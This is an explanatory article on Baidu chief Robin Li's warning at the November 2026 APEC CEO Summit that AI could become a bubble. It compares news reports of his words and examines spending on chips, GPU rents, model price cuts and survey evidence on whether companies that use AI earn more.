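# Robin Li's warning of an AI bubble at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

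## What Robin Li said in Shenzhen

On 17 November 2026 Robin Li, the chairman and chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu, told the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen that artificial intelligence might turn out to be a bubble. In an AI bubble, investment in AI or the share prices of AI companies exceed what later earnings can justify. Li said AI had not yet raised revenue or profit at most companies that use it. He said the fear of a bubble could come true if companies keep using AI without earning more, and he called this the most urgent problem of the year. He did not say that the industry is already in a bubble.

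Li co-founded Baidu, which runs one of China's main search engines and earns much of its income from advertising. *Le patron du géant chinois Baidu pointe le risque de «bulle»* (2026), an AFP report published by Noovo Info, mentions the company's nickname, the "Chinese Google". *李彦宏APEC峰会警示AI泡沫* (2026), a commentary from the Phoenix media group's 凤凰网, points out that Baidu began spending heavily on self-driving cars and other AI years before ChatGPT set off the present wave in 2022. Li spoke the day after Baidu published quarterly results showing fast growth in its AI cloud business and a fall in advertising revenue.

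Li spoke at the CEO Summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific. Business leaders meet at the summit each year in the same week as the heads of government. According to Global Times' *CATL, Baidu, Google and Boeing among global firms* (2026), the summit was planned for 17 and 18 November in a convention centre in the Qianhai area of Shenzhen, under the official theme "To Prosper and Win the Future Together". The organisers expected more than 2,000 participants, including representatives of 115 Fortune Global 500 companies. The leaders' meeting was scheduled for 18 and 19 November.

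Li's complaint had come up at APEC before. At a forum on AI in Chengdu in July, participants said that the next challenge was to turn the technology into benefits for businesses and communities rather than to build more powerful models, according to APEC's *AI Forum Shifts Focus from Breakthroughs to Adoption* (2026). Li's remarks in November probably made news because the head of an AI company used the word "bubble" on a day when investors were waiting for the chipmaker Nvidia's first results since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

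### Layers, tokens and rented computing

Li sorts the AI industry into four layers. Each layer depends on the ones beneath it.

- Chips are at the bottom. The important ones are GPUs, processors that carry out very many calculations at once.
- Cloud infrastructure means the data centres that house these chips, together with the networks and software through which customers reach them.
- Large models are the programs that developers train on the chips, for example the language models behind chatbots.
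- Applications are the products and uses that run on top of a model, such as a robotaxi, an office agent or a customer service tool.

The foundation layers are chips, cloud and models. Li said competition is fiercest there, but companies must ultimately capture the value at the top, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026).

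A token is a small unit of text or data that a model reads or writes. A short English word is often one token and a long one several. Providers count tokens to measure use and calculate bills, so a company's token consumption shows how much it used, but not whether it made anything worth the money. Li had made the same point in May 2026, when he told developers that token consumption measures only the cost of computing and proposed counting "daily active agents" instead, as Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026) reported.

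Li said in Shenzhen that the price of renting GPUs was rising. Many companies rent the GPUs they need over the internet from providers such as Baidu, a business called GPU cloud. Rents go up when customers want more chips than the providers have. Li also mentioned a "Token Exchange" that Baidu has launched to ease the shortage, which connects providers of tokens directly with the companies and individuals who want to buy them.

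### Two appearances in one morning

Li first spoke in the opening business dialogue, which covered the economic outlook of the Asia-Pacific and opportunities for cooperation there. He shared the stage with Robin Zeng, founder of the battery maker CATL; Simon Trott, chief executive of the mining group Rio Tinto; and Suzanne Clark, president of the US Chamber of Commerce. Tian Wei of the Chinese broadcaster CGTN moderated.

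Li set out the four layers in this dialogue. According to *AI应用带来合作机遇 亚太商界呼吁以信任应对风险* (2026), from the business magazine Caixin (财新网), he argued that the other layers release their value only when companies and organisations put AI to work. He gave robots and self-driving cars as examples, since both need chips, cloud infrastructure and models at once.

Li also said that more than a million people die in road accidents every year and that driverless technology is about ten times safer than a human driver. The fullest account of his day, by the news site The Paper, gives no source or method for the safety figure. The financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网) ran that account as *李彦宏：AI在应用层渗透低于预期 不解决可能变成泡沫 这是今年最紧迫的问题* (2026). Baidu has an interest in the figure. Its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, already operates in Dubai and is testing in London and Hong Kong, and Li used the dialogue to ask more APEC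 economies to allow commercial robotaxis, according to 东方财富网's *百度集团董事长李彦宏：AI的最终价值在应用层，期待更多APEC经济体开放Robotaxi商业化运营* (2026).

Zeng asked Li whether today's models are already good enough. Li answered that AI is getting better at improving itself in science and is very good at solving problems as long as somebody tells it clearly what to solve, according to *APEC观察｜如何让AI惠及更多人，十余位企业家支招*, a round-up for the Beijing News (林, 2026). That condition matters for what he said later in the morning, because if the models can do a well-defined task, then much of the difficulty lies with the companies that have to find the task.

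His other appearance was in a session on building an open and inclusive AI ecosystem. 东方财富网's *让人工智能更好惠及企业发展与民众生活* (2026), a Securities Times article, lists five speakers:

- Liao Lin, chairman of the bank ICBC
- the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC
- Michael Miebach, chief executive of Mastercard
- Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree
- Robin Li

*聚焦APEC｜如何共同做大亚太AI合作蛋糕，工商大咖这样说* (唐, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, opens with the question of which phrase beginning with "most" would sum up AI in 2026. Wang chose "most exciting", and Li chose "most urgent". Li made the bubble remark while explaining his choice.

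### Which session, and in which language

There is good evidence that Li gave the warning in the AI ecosystem session. 东方财富网's *百度集团李彦宏：对AI长期发展趋势保持乐观 百度AI业务收入占比未来将持续提升* (2026), a dispatch from the financial news agency Cailian Press, names that session. Caixin's second report of the day, 财新网's *李彦宏：企业要为AI重塑组织架构 百度内部也做了“激进”尝试* (2026), places his description of the competition in the foundation layers in the morning's second session, which was on AI. 胡 and 刘 (2026), in *最激动人心”与“最紧迫”，王兴兴、李彦宏为何对AI有不同体感？*, written for the business news outlet Yicai, pair his answer with that of Wang, who sat on the AI panel and took no part in the opening dialogue.

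Li probably made the bubble remark in Chinese. If so, the English sentences that Reuters put in quotation marks are a translation or an interpreter's version. The Paper reports that Li held one of his two conversations in Chinese and the other in English, but doesn't say which was which. English seems likelier for the opening dialogue, which would leave Chinese for the AI session, because the moderator works for China's international broadcaster and two of the four guests run a British-Australian mining group and an American business lobby. The quotations in Yicai also read like spoken Chinese, loose and a little repetitive. Caixin prints the English word "diffusion" after the Chinese term, as if Li had used it, but this is only weak evidence that he was speaking English, because Chinese technology executives often use English words in Chinese sentences.

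### How the wordings differ

The versions differ only slightly in meaning. Yicai also published an English version, Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026), so readers can compare the same newsroom's Chinese and English.

| Report | Language | The condition | The consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, on AsiaOne | English | we fail to address this | the worry that AI is a bubble "could well become a reality" |
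| AFP, on Noovo Info | French | we do not manage to solve this problem | what everybody dreads, that AI is a bubble, could well become reality |
| Yicai, by 胡 and 刘 | Chinese | we cannot solve this problem | the AI bubble that people worry about may become reality |
| Yicai Global | English | the issue stays unresolved | the AI bubble "could become a reality" |
| The Paper, on 东方财富网 | Chinese | we do not solve this problem | AI may turn into a bubble |
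| Cailian Press, on 东方财富网 | Chinese | the application layer goes on failing to break through | the risk of an AI bubble may show itself |
| Caixin, on 财新网 | Chinese | most companies see no profit growth after using AI | AI has a bubble |

Caixin's version differs from the others in substance. In the others, Li warns of future trouble if nobody fixes the problem. In Caixin's, the condition concerns the present state of companies that use AI. Li also said that most companies have not yet gained. Together, the two statements imply that a bubble already exists, which is a much stronger claim than the one Reuters, AFP, Yicai and The Paper attribute to him.

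The weaker version is better supported. Yicai, The Paper, Reuters and AFP all print theirs as quotations and agree on the main point, while Caixin gives its stronger sentence as a paraphrase. Jornal Económico's *Fundador da Baidu alerta para risco de bolha na inteligência artificial* (2026), which draws on Caixin, puts that paraphrase in quotation marks in Portuguese, as if Li had said it.

Two smaller differences also affect the meaning. In AFP's report, Li asks whether all the companies that use AI see their revenue and profits grow, and answers that most do not yet. Reuters' version of the answer was blunter, "For most, the answer is no", and survives in EconoTimes' *Baidu CEO Warns AI Could Become a Bubble* (2026). Unlike "not yet", it leaves no room for a delay. The Paper has "many companies" where AFP, Reuters and Yicai have "most".

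The reports also differ on which companies he meant. Phoenix's commentary describes them as companies that have invested heavily in AI, which could easily mean the firms that build data centres. AFP, Yicai and The Paper all describe them as companies that use AI. Theirs is the better reading, because his whole argument is about what happens at the top layer.

### The argument in four steps

Li did not number his points. Put in order, they run as follows.

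1. AI finally releases its value at the application layer. Chips, cloud infrastructure and models are worth what companies and organisations manage to do with them.
2. Spending on the foundation layers has multiplied for three years. Li said that it had perhaps doubled each year, or more than doubled, and that token consumption and the rent for computing power were rising too.
3. Diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across companies and the economy, is below expectations. Most companies that already use AI see no clear rise in revenue or profit.
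4. If the industry does not solve this, the bubble that people fear could become real.

Spending that doubles every year, as in step 2, is eight times as high after three years. Li offered the doubling as a rough impression, not a statistic. For step 3, the reports attribute no figures to him for either the share of companies or the size of the gains.

Li counted rising rents and rising token use among the costs, though both would normally be signs of healthy demand. According to Caixin's report of the AI session, many companies have bought usage allowances for their employees, which is one reason token consumption has grown so quickly. When employees use these allowances, they add to the total whether or not the company sells anything more as a result. The growth in tokens therefore shows that companies are trying AI and paying for it, but not that they are earning from it.

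Step 4 needs one more premise, which Li does not state in the reports. The money that pays for chips, data centres and models must ultimately come from the people and companies that use applications. If using AI does not make those companies richer, they have little reason to keep paying more for it each year, and whoever built the foundation layers expecting those payments will have built too much. This premise makes the fourth step reasonable, but Li did not say how many companies would have to profit, or by when, for the danger to pass.

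### Urgent, conditional, and still optimistic

According to Yicai, Li said companies first need to find the uses that really suit AI, so that applications bring in revenue and profit. He added that they would also have to reorganise their work around AI. He had raised this theme the week before at Baidu World, his company's annual conference, according to TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026).

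He expected the effort to succeed. Reuters reported that he called AI an "inevitable trend" and remains optimistic about it, and Cailian Press reported that he expects AI to bring in a growing share of Baidu's revenue. Phoenix included a remark that the agencies left out, in which Li said that there is no lack of demand for AI, but that people need time to understand it. If that is his considered view, he thinks the returns are late. Investors who paid for quick returns may then lose money even if the technology works out well in the end.

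## The four layers of the AI industry and where the money goes

Li begins by claiming that the foundation layers release their value only through applications, and that spending on those layers has grown very fast. The first claim describes what economists call derived demand, where people want one thing only because they need it to make another. A bakery, for example, buys flour because its customers buy bread, and if they stop, it stops buying flour, however good the flour is. On Li's account, demand for GPUs depends on demand for applications in the same way.

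### Following 100 yuan down the layers

In a hypothetical example, a law firm pays 100 yuan for a tool that checks contracts. The company behind the tool has no model of its own, so it buys tokens from a model developer. The model developer rents GPUs from a cloud company, which buys them from a chip maker.

| Layer | Receives | Keeps for its own costs and profit | Pays to the layer below |
|---|---|---|---|
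| Application | 100 yuan | 40 yuan | 60 yuan |
| Model | 60 yuan | 20 yuan | 40 yuan |
| Cloud | 40 yuan | 15 yuan | 25 yuan |
| Chips | 25 yuan | 25 yuan | nothing |

The four companies keep a total of 100 yuan, which is all the money that came in. Their revenues add up to 225 yuan because the same money counts as revenue again each time it moves down a layer. Adding up AI companies' sales therefore overestimates what customers spend on AI.

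Suppose the cloud company expects customers to spend four times as much next year, and orders 100 yuan of chips instead of 25. The law firm's money still covers 25 yuan of that order, and shareholders and lenders pay the other 75. The chip maker's sales quadruple, and its accounts look the same as if the law firm had quadrupled its spending.

If customers later spend 400 yuan, the cloud company guessed right. If they still spend 100, it already owns enough chips for four years, assuming they last that long, and it stops ordering. The chip maker is in the layer furthest from the customer, so its sales rise the most and could also fall the most. In this case they drop from 100 yuan to almost nothing, well below the 25 that customers could have supported.

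Accounting rules make the rise look even better. Chips and data centres count as capital expenditure, or spending on assets that last for years, so the buyer deducts their cost from profit over several years. The chip maker records the whole 100 yuan as revenue at once, but if the cloud company spreads the cost over five years, it records only 20 yuan in the first. Both can report healthy profits that year, mostly on money that no customer has paid yet.

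Investors can also fund model developers. A model developer might take in 60 yuan from application companies and pay 90 yuan for computing, with its investors covering the loss. The cloud company and the chip maker then earn real profits from customers who could not pay their bills without investors' money.

So Li's first step correctly describes where the money must eventually come from, with some exceptions. A government may buy chips for strategic reasons, and a laboratory may train models for a goal that has little to do with today's applications. But derived demand can lag behind spending for as long as investors are willing to wait, and it doesn't determine which layer keeps the money.

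### Who earns the profit now

The company that creates value doesn't always capture it. The contract checker creates value if it saves the law firm work worth more than the tool costs to provide, and whoever keeps the difference captures that value. Competition may push the tool's price so low that the law firm keeps most of the difference, or a supplier several layers down may keep most of it if it sells something scarce.

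At present, profit is easiest to find in the bottom layer. Nvidia, whose GPUs run most of the world's large models, earned $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is 56 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. Revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier.

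Nvidia's customers are mostly one layer up, in the cloud. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of the quarter's revenue. Companies that run the largest data centres paid $60.1 billion of that, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises paid the other $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year before. Nvidia is also taking a risk on the future by raising its supply commitments to $390 billion from $279 billion.

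Chinese chip makers are growing just as fast from a much smaller base, but they don't all make money. The figures below come from a Yicai market report, *英伟达GPU租赁价格上涨，摩尔、寒武纪、壁仞等国产算力股走强* (张, 2026).

- Cambricon earned 3.7 billion yuan on revenue of 9.5 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, a margin of 39%.
- Moore Threads made 49 million yuan on 1.55 billion of revenue in the third quarter, its first quarter in profit before one-off items.
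- MetaX made 27 million yuan on 1.5 billion in the same quarter.
- Enflame lost about 122 million yuan on 1.2 billion.

In the cloud layer, profit depends on what a company owns. Firms that rent out their own GPUs are doing very well. Net profit at Sharetronic, a Chinese GPU rental firm, rose 339% in the first three quarters, according to 中财网's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026), a digest of brokers' research. Firms that own mainly data centre buildings are struggling, even though they have no space left to let. Sinnet, an independent data centre operator, made a profit of 61 million yuan in the first half of 2026, down 47%, on revenue of 3.3 billion yuan, a margin of less than 2%.

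The shortage of data centre space has filled operators' order books, but they still capture very little of the money. 中财网's *算力机柜“一柜难求”背后：产业链中游压力显现* (2026), which gives Sinnet's figures, explains why with reporting from two data centre hubs in western China. The big technology companies that rent the space bargain hard. Expensive copper has added a third to construction costs, according to one investor in Qingyang. Newer chips need liquid cooling and higher ceilings, so the oldest buildings may end up empty. A manager at China Telecom's centre in Qingyang expects a building to take eight to ten years to earn back its cost.

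In the model layer, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models are among the most used in the world, relies heavily on investors. It sells access to other software developers but has no paid plan for ordinary users. 刘 (2026), in *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了*, cites media reports that DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in October from nearly 30 institutions. One of them was CATL, whose founder shared the stage with Li in Shenzhen. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the goal was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, and compared some of today's business opportunities to sesame seeds. Applications in use today do not fund this kind of spending.

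Profit in the application layer is much harder to measure. Many of the best-known Chinese applications belong to companies that also sell models and cloud services, and a company's total profit does not show how much its application earned. Some of these applications don't earn much yet because their owners give them away. An independent application company gains when models get cheaper, since tokens are one of its main costs, but it keeps that gain only if its rivals don't pass the same saving on to customers.

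### Whether spending has really doubled

Li's estimate that spending at least doubles each year looks about right for the latest year, at least for chips.

Nvidia's sales are a useful guide to data centre spending because they are what its customers spend on its products. Nvidia reports that its data centre revenue grew 110% over the year. Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, so total spending may have grown at a different rate.

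China's three state telecom operators are rapidly increasing their spending on computing. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network, 71% more than a year earlier. Spending on computing rose by 97% at China Telecom and by more than 80% at China Unicom, according to 中财网. Based on the shares of capital expenditure it gives, the three spent about 40 billion yuan on computing in those six months. That is small compared with Nvidia's sales, but other companies are doing much of the building in China. In the same half-year, the city of Zhongwei in Ningxia signed contracts worth 188.5 billion yuan for eight very large computing centres, according to 潮新闻's *算力产业“下沉”，五线小城站上AI风口* (2026). That is nearly six times the city's economic output over the same period.

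Some of this money comes from investors rather than customers. 利通电子, a Chinese company that rents out computing, plans to raise 5 billion yuan by selling new shares and to put 4 billion of it into a computing centre in Zhongwei, according to 中财网. Li said that internet firms such as his own company, Baidu, used to own few physical assets but now have to buy so much computing power that they increasingly depend on capital, Yicai reported.

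### What Li meant by fierce competition

Caixin quotes Li describing the foundation layers with the character 卷. It means "to roll up", and Chinese speakers use it for competition in which everyone works harder but no one ends up better off. Li pointed to the rise in spending, rents and token use, and to how quickly new models replace old ones.

The word fits model prices best. *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen models on its coding platform during American working hours to win users from US rivals. *Alibaba unveils biggest Qwen model as DeepSeek deepens China's AI price war* (Wang, 2026), published in August, the day after Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, reports that DeepSeek's low-cost V4-Flash had made the price war worse.

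Alibaba replaced that model as its flagship after little more than three months. Qwen4-Max went on general sale on 16 November, the day before Li spoke, and costs 25% less per token in Singapore than its predecessor, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen4-Max Pricing in Singapore Undercuts Qwen3.8-Max by 25%* (2026). On Alibaba's own test of office work, the average cost of a task fell 58%, from 26.58 yuan to 11.16, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). If the Singapore discount applied to the test, the rest of the saving came from the new model using about 44% fewer tokens for the same work.

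Tencent launched Hy4 flash on the same day. In Tencent's internal tests, the model cost one-twentieth as much per task as the full Hy4, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy4 flash, cutting AI task costs by 95%* (2026). The list price is 28 US cents per million output tokens, and Tencent was offering half off. Users of WorkBuddy, Tencent's office application, could use the model for free until 30 November. The price is low partly because Hy4 flash uses only 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters at each step (parameters are the numbers a model learns in training).

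Both companies measured the savings on their own tests, so the exact percentages deserve more caution than the list prices, which are very low. Cheap models help the application layer, where Li wants the value to end up, but hurt developers that sell little besides access to a model, because their customers can switch to a cheaper one within weeks.

### Why rents are rising while models get cheaper

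Computing has moved in the opposite direction. Four publications report rents for Nvidia chips, each using a slightly different measure. 中财网 gives the monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* uses data from the firm Silicon Data, and 快科技's *英伟达H200租赁价暴涨143%* (2026) draws on a report by the venture investor a16z. 张 reports what Nvidia told investors on its November results call. The H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300 are from the newer Blackwell generation.

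| Source | Chip and contract | Period in 2026 | Change in rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 中财网 | H100 server, around Beijing | June to November | up 48%, from 65,000 to 96,000 yuan a month |
| 钛媒体 | B200, immediate rental | May to November | up 28% |
| 钛媒体 | B200, 12-month contract | May to November | up 22% |
| 钛媒体 | B200, 24-month contract | May to November | up 14% |
| 快科技 | H200 | January to October | up 143% |
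| 快科技 | B200 | January to October | up 111% |
| 张 | B300 | since launch | up more than 60% |

The two figures for the immediate rental of a B200 start from different months, so both can be right. Its rent fell early in the year, at one point to about 23% below the January level, then recovered sharply in April and May. If both figures are right, most of the year's rise had already happened by May. Published rents are also less reliable than share prices because there is no central exchange. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the research firm builds its index by polling cloud companies and their customers, and that it also helps AI laboratories find chips to rent.

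Renting a B200 short-term costs 28% more than in May, while a two-year commitment costs only 14% more, which suggests that people in the market expect the shortage to ease. Rental companies seem keen to lock in today's prices. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based company that rents out GPUs, raised its on-demand rates by 17% to 21% from 1 October, its second general increase of the year, and new contracts usually require a three-year term and 30% to 40% upfront, according to 中财网's *Nebius二次提价17%-21% 算力租赁价格中枢上移* (2026). These terms move risk from the rental company to the renter, who has to pay whether or not the applications find customers.

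A model developer that rents its chips faces both rising rents and falling prices for its own product. If it paid the Beijing rents and cut its prices by 25%, it would need to produce about twice as many tokens per hour of chip time to keep rent at the same share of its revenue. The Qwen and Hy4 figures suggest that better software can deliver that for a while. Alibaba and Tencent also run their own clouds, so part of the rent smaller rivals pay would be income for them.

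The shortage reached ordinary users in the week of the summit. On 16 November, users of DeepSeek's free app and website reported new daily limits, which some hit within two hours. Long conversations could not be continued in the app after a few days without activity. The messages users saw cited a lack of computing power. DeepSeek had published no unified policy on the limits, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). The paid service for developers has separate rules. DeepSeek's status page had also listed at least five disruptions since the start of October, one lasting five hours.

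American export limits make matters worse in China. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data centre computing chips sold to China in its forecast for the next quarter. On the morning of Li's speech, Caixin reported that the United States was also restricting GPU exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil, and described this in the headline of its technology briefing as blocking China's access to computing power. DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026) adds that Nvidia wants at least 51% of the service under new overseas cloud contracts to go to customers outside China, but the site labels that item as machine-written, so the claim needs a better source.

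Chinese chip makers gain from these limits. The market research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to rise by more than 83% in 2026, according to 张. That is far less than the growth in demand. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, put demand growth at 417% in the year to the first quarter, while supply grew 128%.

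### Does sold-out capacity refute the warning?

According to CCTV Finance's *算力，靠抢！百万级产能缺口，订单排到三年后* (2026), a computing park in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, has orders for the next three years, and customers reserved its capacity before the builders had finished, whereas in an AI bubble one would expect data centres to be half empty. Chinese users and companies were consuming more than 140 trillion tokens a day by the end of March 2026, over a thousand times as many as in early 2024. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 59.2 trillion tokens in the week before the summit, up from 15.8 trillion in a week two months earlier.

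This objection is serious because the chips are running and people are waiting for more. Li answers that tokens are a cost to the buyer, often paid as staff allowances.

He is certainly right about what a token count measures. Qwen4-Max does a task with fewer tokens than its predecessor, so a company that switches to it will use fewer tokens for the same work. A badly designed agent that repeats its steps will use more tokens and achieve nothing more. Token use can therefore grow much faster than useful work, or more slowly.

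The point about allowances is harder to judge. A company that buys one has decided that AI is worth trying, but a first purchase is little evidence of results. A renewal a year later at a higher price would be much stronger evidence. The reports of Li's speech don't include a figure for the share of tokens that comes from staff allowances, and some of the growth clearly has other causes. Developers on OpenRouter generally pay for what they use, so employer-provided accounts wouldn't explain a tripling of their use of a model in two months.

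Those developers' payments are probably the strongest evidence against Li. But they are revenue for the supplier and a cost for the developers, so they show that the developers expect AI to be worth the money, not whether it has raised their profits.

Li's answer is stronger for the lower layers, where the buyers are often other AI companies. The Ulanqab park's customers are mainly large technology and AI firms, according to CCTV Finance. China Mobile's centre in Zhongwei leases cabinets and whole buildings mostly to internet companies, some of which act as "second landlords" and sublet parts of the capacity to smaller firms, according to 潮新闻. These orders reflect what technology companies expect to need, and their investors' money pays for some of it. Several contracts may separate the law firm in the example from the data centre.

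High rents also partly reflect limited supply. Export limits, limited power and slow construction would push rents up even if demand grew moderately. According to 快科技, the a16z report does not say whether the demand comes from agents or from companies using AI at scale, and it leaves out data centre capacity and power limits. DeepSeek's queues are also weak evidence of paying demand, because a free service can run out of capacity even if nobody is willing to pay for it, though some users complained that they would gladly have paid.

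The shortage shows that demand for computing is real, and Li himself has said that AI has no lack of demand. But the shortage cannot show that demand will last at these prices. That depends on whether people at the top of the chain still find the bills worth paying once their trial budgets run out.

### When one company sells at every layer

Some companies operate in more than one of the four layers. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max to developers through its cloud and uses it in its own applications, including QwenWork and the coding tool Qoder. Tencent offers Hy4 flash to developers through a cloud service and uses it in WorkBuddy and its chatbot Yuanbao. The American developer Anthropic sells its Claude models to companies that build applications, as well as its own coding and chat products. Baidu has a business in all four layers.

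Chip makers are also expanding into higher layers. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, according to secwatch.observer. On the day of Robin Li's speech, Caixin reported that Nvidia's rival AMD was paying $8.2 billion for World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's AI company.

This makes each layer's profit depend partly on bookkeeping. When Tencent gives WorkBuddy users a free model, its accountants can treat the computing as a cost of the application, the model or the cloud, and each choice makes a different layer look unprofitable. It also changes who might benefit if Li is right about applications. An independent maker of office software may buy tokens from a company that also sells a rival product and can run that product at cost. Even if value moves up to the application layer, it could therefore go to the same few companies that now compete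 in models and computing.

The blurring weakens Li's main point less, because the law firm that pays the 100 yuan is outside all four layers, and a supplier that owns all of them needs the firm's money as much as four separate companies would.

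## Whether companies that use AI earn more

Li gave no figures for his claim that most companies using AI have seen no clear rise in revenue or profit. The complaint was at least a year old. In November 2025, the German broadcaster DW's *AI bubble about to pop as returns on investment fall short?* listed "elusive profits" among the reasons people were warning about the boom.

Reports word Li's claim differently, which affects how to test it. The Reuters report on AsiaOne refers to a lack of "significant" gains, so a small gain wouldn't contradict him. In Shenzhen TV's version, the bubble may become real if companies adopt AI to raise efficiency and then find that revenue and profit have not gone up, so higher efficiency alone wouldn't contradict him either.

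### From an hour saved to a yuan of profit

Suppose a lawyer at the firm in the earlier example needed ten hours to check a batch of contracts, and needs seven with AI.

- The time saved is three hours.
- Productivity is output per hour of work. The firm's productivity rises if the lawyer fills the three hours with other useful work, or goes home and the firm doesn't pay for them.
- Revenue rises only if the firm sells something extra, such as more contract checks.
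- Profit is revenue minus costs. It rises if the extra revenue and the saving in wages together come to more than the AI bill.

If the lawyer is on a fixed salary and spends the three hours checking the same contracts more carefully, the clients may get better work. But unless they pay more for it, the firm's profit falls by the price of the AI tool.

Jonas Prising, who runs the staffing company ManpowerGroup, said that AI had made individuals more effective without automatically making their organisations more effective. He calls this "ghost efficiency", according to *AI生产力悖论* (2026), a Xinhua report from a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June. His panel also discussed companies that had seen no measurable effect from AI in three years.

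### What chief executives report

In late 2025, the accounting firm PwC, whose global chairman sat on the AI panel with Li, asked 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories how AI had affected their company's revenue and costs over the previous 12 months. This is almost exactly Li's question. According to PwC's *Leading through uncertainty in the age of AI* (2026), 30% reported higher revenue and 26% reported lower costs. The breakdown by revenue and costs together is more useful than these totals, because a company whose revenue and costs both rose may have gained nothing.

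| | Revenue fell | Revenue unchanged | Revenue rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs fell | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| Costs unchanged | 0% | 42% | 8% |
| Costs rose | 1% | 12% | 9% |

The shares add up to 98%, probably because of rounding and missing answers. AI should have raised profit at the 33% of companies where either revenue or costs improved and the other didn't get worse. At another 10%, revenue and costs moved in the same direction, so profit could have risen or fallen. Even if it rose at all of those, only 43% of companies would have gained. Another 13% had higher costs and no extra revenue.

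These percentages cover all the companies in the survey, including any that don't use AI, whereas Li was talking only about those that do. Excluding the non-users would probably make little difference. McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* reports that 88% of respondents to the consultancy's 2025 survey worked for organisations that used AI in at least one part of the business. If the same share of the companies in PwC's survey used AI, between 38% and 49% of those users would have made more profit, which is still a minority.

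McKinsey's own figure for profit is close to the lower end. In its full survey of almost 2,000 people, 39% said AI had any effect on their organisation's operating profit, and most of them attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI. Only 7% said their organisation had fully scaled AI, so many of the companies using AI in these surveys are still at an early stage.

One weakness of the evidence is that the executives had to estimate what their companies would have earned without AI, since nobody can observe it. An executive who has spent heavily on AI has a reason to see a benefit, but the head of a large company may never hear of a small saving in one department. PwC and McKinsey also sell advice on how to adopt AI, so they benefit from a finding that most companies are doing it badly.

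*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by the economists Ivan Yotzov, Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, has a better sample. They surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, at companies chosen to represent each economy. About 70% of the companies used AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected employment or productivity in the previous three years. This is a worse result than PwC's, even though productivity gains are normally easier to achieve than profit gains. The executives did expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the following three years.

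### Whether 2026 was different

All three surveys mainly describe AI as it was in 2025 or earlier. During 2026 companies could increasingly give whole tasks to agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out many steps on their own. If agents had quickly made AI profitable, Li's claim might have been out of date by the time he made it.

PwC's *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026) is the best available check. PwC surveyed 351 of the same chief executives again between 15 May and 22 June. Of these, 18% reported only lower costs, 4% only higher revenue and 9% both, or 31% in all. The nearest equivalents in the table above are 13%, 8% and 12%, or 33% in all. The total hardly changed, but the gains seem to have moved from revenue towards costs.

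I would not conclude much from that shift, because the 351 executives were not typical of the whole group. In late 2025, 39% of them were very or extremely confident about the coming year's revenue, compared with 30% of all the executives.

Individual executives' answers were much less stable than the totals. About half (51%) reported a different effect of AI on their business in the second survey than they had eight months earlier, for example none instead of positive. Some companies may have gained a benefit and then lost it, for instance when the price of a tool went up. Perhaps more likely, many executives can't judge the effect well and gave a different guess the second time. Such guessing would make the exact percentages unreliable, but it wouldn't hide a large, widespread rise in profit.

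### Chinese industrial companies

Li runs a Chinese company that sells mainly to Chinese customers, so evidence from China is especially relevant. In each of the first three quarters of 2026, the private Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business surveyed more than 2,000 of the country's larger industrial companies about AI.

In the second quarter, only 10.4% of the surveyed companies used AI, according to *告别“硬件囤积”，深扎“系统集成”* (2026), a survey analysis published by The Paper. Among those that answered a question about AI's effect on their operations, 88.4% reported an improvement. This looks like strong evidence against Li's warning, and it comes from companies that paid for the technology.

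But most of them reported only a slight improvement, and the share reporting a significant one fell from 41.7% in the first quarter to 37.5%. The question was also about operations in general, so a factory manager could report an improvement because machines broke down less often, whether or not the factory earned more. Making production more efficient was by far the most common reason for using AI, given by 61.6% of users. Their answers are therefore compatible with Li's claim, at least in Shenzhen TV's version.

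According to the analysis, the figure fell from 41.7% to 37.5% because companies spent less of their AI budget on hardware and more on internal systems, which take longer to pay off. That may be right, but the fall could also be due to chance. The survey included 1,809 companies that did not use AI, which implies only about 210 that did. With samples of that size, a difference of four percentage points between two quarters is well within the margin of error.

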